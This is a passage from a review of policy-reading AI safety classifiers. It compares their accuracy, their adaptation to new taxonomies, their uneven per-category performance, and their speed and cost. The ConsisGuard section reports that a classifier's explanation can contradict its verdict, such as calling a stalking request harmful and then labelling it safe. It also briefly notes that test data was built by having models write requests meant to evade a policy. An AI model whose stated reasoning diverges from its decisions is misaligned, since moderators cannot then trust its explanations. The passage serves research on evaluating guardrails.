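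SingGuard's average accuracy was 74.2%, compared with 64.7% for Qwen3-VL-8B and 70.9% for a larger general model, Qwen3-32B-Thinking. A classifier that passed everything would have scored 50%. Models wrote the test's new rules and checked which items each rule covered, much as they had for the training data. Rules written by a platform's lawyers might be harder to follow.

### Familiar and unfamiliar taxonomies

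A high score on the taxonomy a model trained on doesn't show that it can apply a new one. *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (Nandwana, Lim and colleagues, 2025) gives a good example of the difference in Roblox Guard 1.0, a text classifier from the online gaming platform Roblox, built on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers trained it on 384,233 examples and kept each public dataset's own categories instead of merging them, so that the model would learn to work with many taxonomies. They also varied the order in which it had to give its reasoning, label and category.

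About 45% of the examples were synthetic. One language model read Roblox's policy and wrote requests designed to get around it, three others answered them, and further models judged whether the answers broke the policy.

The accompanying benchmark contains 2,872 exchanges in 23 categories, with 1,980 of the exchanges in the category "None". Seven other categories have five examples or fewer each, so they hardly affect the overall score. Those seven include soliciting donations and selling random items, the kinds of rule that make Roblox's taxonomy unusual.

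Roblox Guard's F1 on this benchmark was 79.6%, well above GPT-4o's 66.3%. But the taxonomy was familiar, because the model's training included synthetic data that came from Roblox's own policy, although Nandwana and colleagues write that it does well here "without requiring any task-specific tuning". Without the synthetic data, it scored 20.3%. Faulty output may explain part of the drop, since that version gave no valid answers at all on a different benchmark.

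Its results on datasets it hadn't trained on were mixed. It had the best F1 of seven systems on ToxicChat (79.1%) and SafeRLHF (69.9%), but the lowest on OpenAI's moderation dataset (70.3%).

The clearest evidence that reading the rule helps comes from *RSafe* (Zheng, Ji and colleagues, 2025). They trained RSafe, a 7-billion-parameter model, on about 10,000 examples with one list of 18 categories, and rewarded it for reasoning before reaching the right verdict. They then tested it on WildGuardTest, a dataset it hadn't trained on. Its F1 was 0.772 with its usual list and 0.823 with WildGuardTest's own categories. The model and items were the same, so the improvement came from the text of the rules. Llama Guard 3, which has fixed categories, also scored 0.772, so RSafe outperformed it only when given the right list. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that users who can't identify or describe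 the right categories won't get the full benefit.

Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *GSPR*, trained a model on 19 taxonomies containing 167 rules. They varied which rules appeared in the prompt and rewarded the model for naming the broken rule as well as for its verdict. They compared the model with a version of RSafe they retrained on the same data, and with the smaller version of gpt-oss-safeguard, a policy-reading model that OpenAI released in October 2025. In the table, "familiar" and "unseen" refer to GSPR's training, and the figures are average accuracies.

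| System | Familiar: verdict | Familiar: rule | Unseen: verdict | Unseen: rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSPR (built on Qwen3-8B) | 86.4% | 77.9% | 93.1% | 79.9% |
| Qwen3-8B without this training | 83.9% | 72.1% | 92.7% | 76.5% |
| RSafe, retrained on Qwen3-8B | 84.0% | 21.7% | 91.8% | 18.5% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 79.7% | 63.3% | 89.0% | 71.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 78.6% | 1.8% | 91.8% | 6.0% |

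Verdicts were more accurate on unseen taxonomies because those datasets were easier. Most systems got over 95% of verdicts right on two of the four datasets. Llama Guard 3 almost never named the right rule but still got 91.8% of verdicts right, so a model can do well on verdicts without using the supplied policy.

Naming the rule is a better test of whether a classifier reads it. On this test, GSPR's training added only 3.4 points to Qwen3-8B's score on unseen taxonomies, but it added 25 points to that of a weaker starting model, Qwen2.5-7B (from 54.5% to 79.7%). The training apparently teaches weaker models something that stronger ones can already do.

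RSafe's low scores for naming the rule are partly unfair because its training rewarded only the verdict. When Li and colleagues kept that reward but varied the rules and asked for a category, accuracy at naming the rule on familiar taxonomies rose from 21.7% to 66.0%. In this test, gpt-oss-safeguard did worse than an ordinary Qwen3-8B on all four measures, but the result comes from one team using its own prompts, and a policy written for gpt-oss-safeguard might work better.

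### Uneven performance across categories

A classifier's average score can hide a category in which it hardly works. *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) builds a benchmark from more than 150 real policies in eight areas, including social media, finance, law and education. The policies yielded over 400 risk categories and 1,000 specific rules. The researchers had language models with few safeguards write examples that broke each rule, then had those examples rewritten to comply with it. Together, the two sets contain more than 100,000 examples.

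The test covered 19 guardrails, but not Roblox Guard, SingGuard, GSPR, RSafe or gpt-oss-safeguard. On Instagram's rules, the average F1 was 0.715 for hate speech and 0.273 for identity misrepresentation. Many guardrails have no category for identity misrepresentation, so a model that reads Instagram's rule might do much better on it, but this test can't confirm that.

Kang and colleagues also compared four generations of Meta's Llama Guard on Instagram's rules. Average F1 rose from 0.294 in the first version to 0.605 in the fourth, and F1 on misinformation rose from 0.045 to 0.692. On hate speech, F1 fell from 0.777 in version 3 to 0.734 in version 4. They conclude that newer models cover more risks but can get worse at common ones.

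The fall on hate speech is small, but their results for other policies contain much larger losses:

| Source of the rules | Llama Guard 2 | Llama Guard 3 (8B) | Llama Guard 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 0.478 | 0.370 | 0.053 |
| GDPR, the EU's data protection law | 0.644 | 0.327 | 0.060 |

Instagram belongs to Meta, and its rules resemble Llama Guard's taxonomy. Newer versions of Llama Guard seem better at applying Meta's rules but worse at applying some rules written by others.

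Another of their conclusions, that small guardrails can match large ones, rests partly on a misleading average. The 1-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 had an average F1 of 0.485, compared with 0.423 for the 8-billion-parameter version. But the smaller model's F1 and recall imply a precision of about 0.5 in every area, which is about what random guessing would achieve, since half the examples were harmful.

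### When the explanation and the verdict disagree

Many policy-reading classifiers explain their verdicts, which should help a moderator check them. *ConsisGuard* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) found that the explanation and verdict sometimes contradict each other. In under-enforcement, the explanation identifies a harm but the verdict is "safe". For example, a classifier might write that a request seeks help stalking a particular woman, then label it "safe". In over-enforcement, the verdict is "unsafe" even though the explanation describes an acceptable request.

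Both errors occurred in a model trained on ordinary written explanations. To reduce them, Wang and colleagues had a teacher model write explanations for the correct verdicts. They kept those that applied the policy properly and led to the verdict, and trained a new model on them. They also adjusted the new model's internal activations to strengthen the link between its reasoning and its verdict.

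Wang and colleagues scored consistency by judging whether the explanation applied the policy correctly and whether the verdict followed from it. On harmful prompts, the 7-billion-parameter model's score rose from 8.02 to 9.39, apparently out of 10, and its F1 rose from 69.9% to 81.6%. But in a separate comparison, a standard method that trains on preferred answers gave a higher consistency score (9.65 against 9.36) and a slightly lower F1 (80.7% against 81.6%). A more consistent classifier isn't necessarily more accurate, since an explanation and a verdict can agree and both be wrong. They also relied on automated evaluators for these scores and acknowledge that broader human validation is needed.

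Contradictions between a model's explanation and its decision matter most in appeals. A moderator who reads an explanation that the model didn't follow may correct the wrong part of the rule.

### Speed, cost and human agreement

Explanations take time to generate. SingGuard took 0.43 seconds per item in fast mode, 0.67 in hybrid mode and 7.28 in slow mode. At those speeds, one copy of the model would take about 5, 8 or 84 days to process a million posts one at a time. The hybrid average implies that the model reasoned at length about fewer than one item in ten, yet hybrid mode was almost as accurate as slow mode on changed rules (73.8% against 74.2%).

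Roblox Guard took 0.87 seconds for a typical exchange. GSPR averaged 78 words per verdict, compared with 371 for the untrained Qwen3-8B, so explanations don't have to be long.

A platform with a stable taxonomy may not need any of this. Waibl and colleagues compared specialised guardrails with general models on clear-cut prompts:

| System | Harmful prompts caught | Harmless prompts flagged | Seconds per prompt | Cost per 1,000 prompts |
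|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B (specialised) | 94.9% | 0.0% | 0.19 | $0.129 |
| gpt-oss-120b (general) | 93.5% | 0.3% | 0.72 | $0.064 |

The difference in detection was not statistically significant. Processing prompts in batches cut the specialised model's cost to $0.004 per 1,000 prompts, so cost depends heavily on how a company runs the model. A general model's main advantage is that a company can put a different policy in the prompt.

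There is less evidence on whether these systems agree with people. For Roblox's benchmark, three policy experts labelled each exchange, and a label counted if two agreed. On a separate set that experts had labelled, GPT-4o caught 90.4% of violations and wrongly flagged 9.3% of acceptable exchanges. The models that labelled SingGuard's data agreed with human verdicts more than 90% of the time on an internal test. But neither test covered rules that had just changed. A useful study would give moderators and a classifier the same new rule and items, and measure how often they agree. If the moderators disagreed with one another, the rule would probably need rewriting.

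### What a new rule can't provide

Rewriting the rule works when its wording is the problem. For example, a new version of OpenAI's self-harm/intent category could exclude role-play, and a policy-reading classifier could apply it without anyone relabelling old conversations. The rule's writers still have to choose a definition. *SingGuard* warns that ambiguous, incomplete or conflicting rules can lead to inconsistent verdicts.

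A new rule doesn't help when the item lacks the facts needed to apply it. Suppose two users upload identical generated pictures of a woman in her underwear. One user meant to depict a colleague, and the other invented a woman who happens to look just like her. A rule against sexualised images of real people without their consent might treat these uploads differently if it depends on whom the user meant to depict. But the item x and the policy P are the same in both cases, so a classifier that gives consistent answers must return the same verdict for both, however well it is trained.

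The same limit applies to realistic war footage of unknown origin, and to skews that appear only across many outputs.

The platform can sometimes add the missing facts, such as a file's origin or a complaint from the person depicted, to the input. The classifier can then apply a rule that refers to those facts, but someone still has to check that the complaint is genuine.
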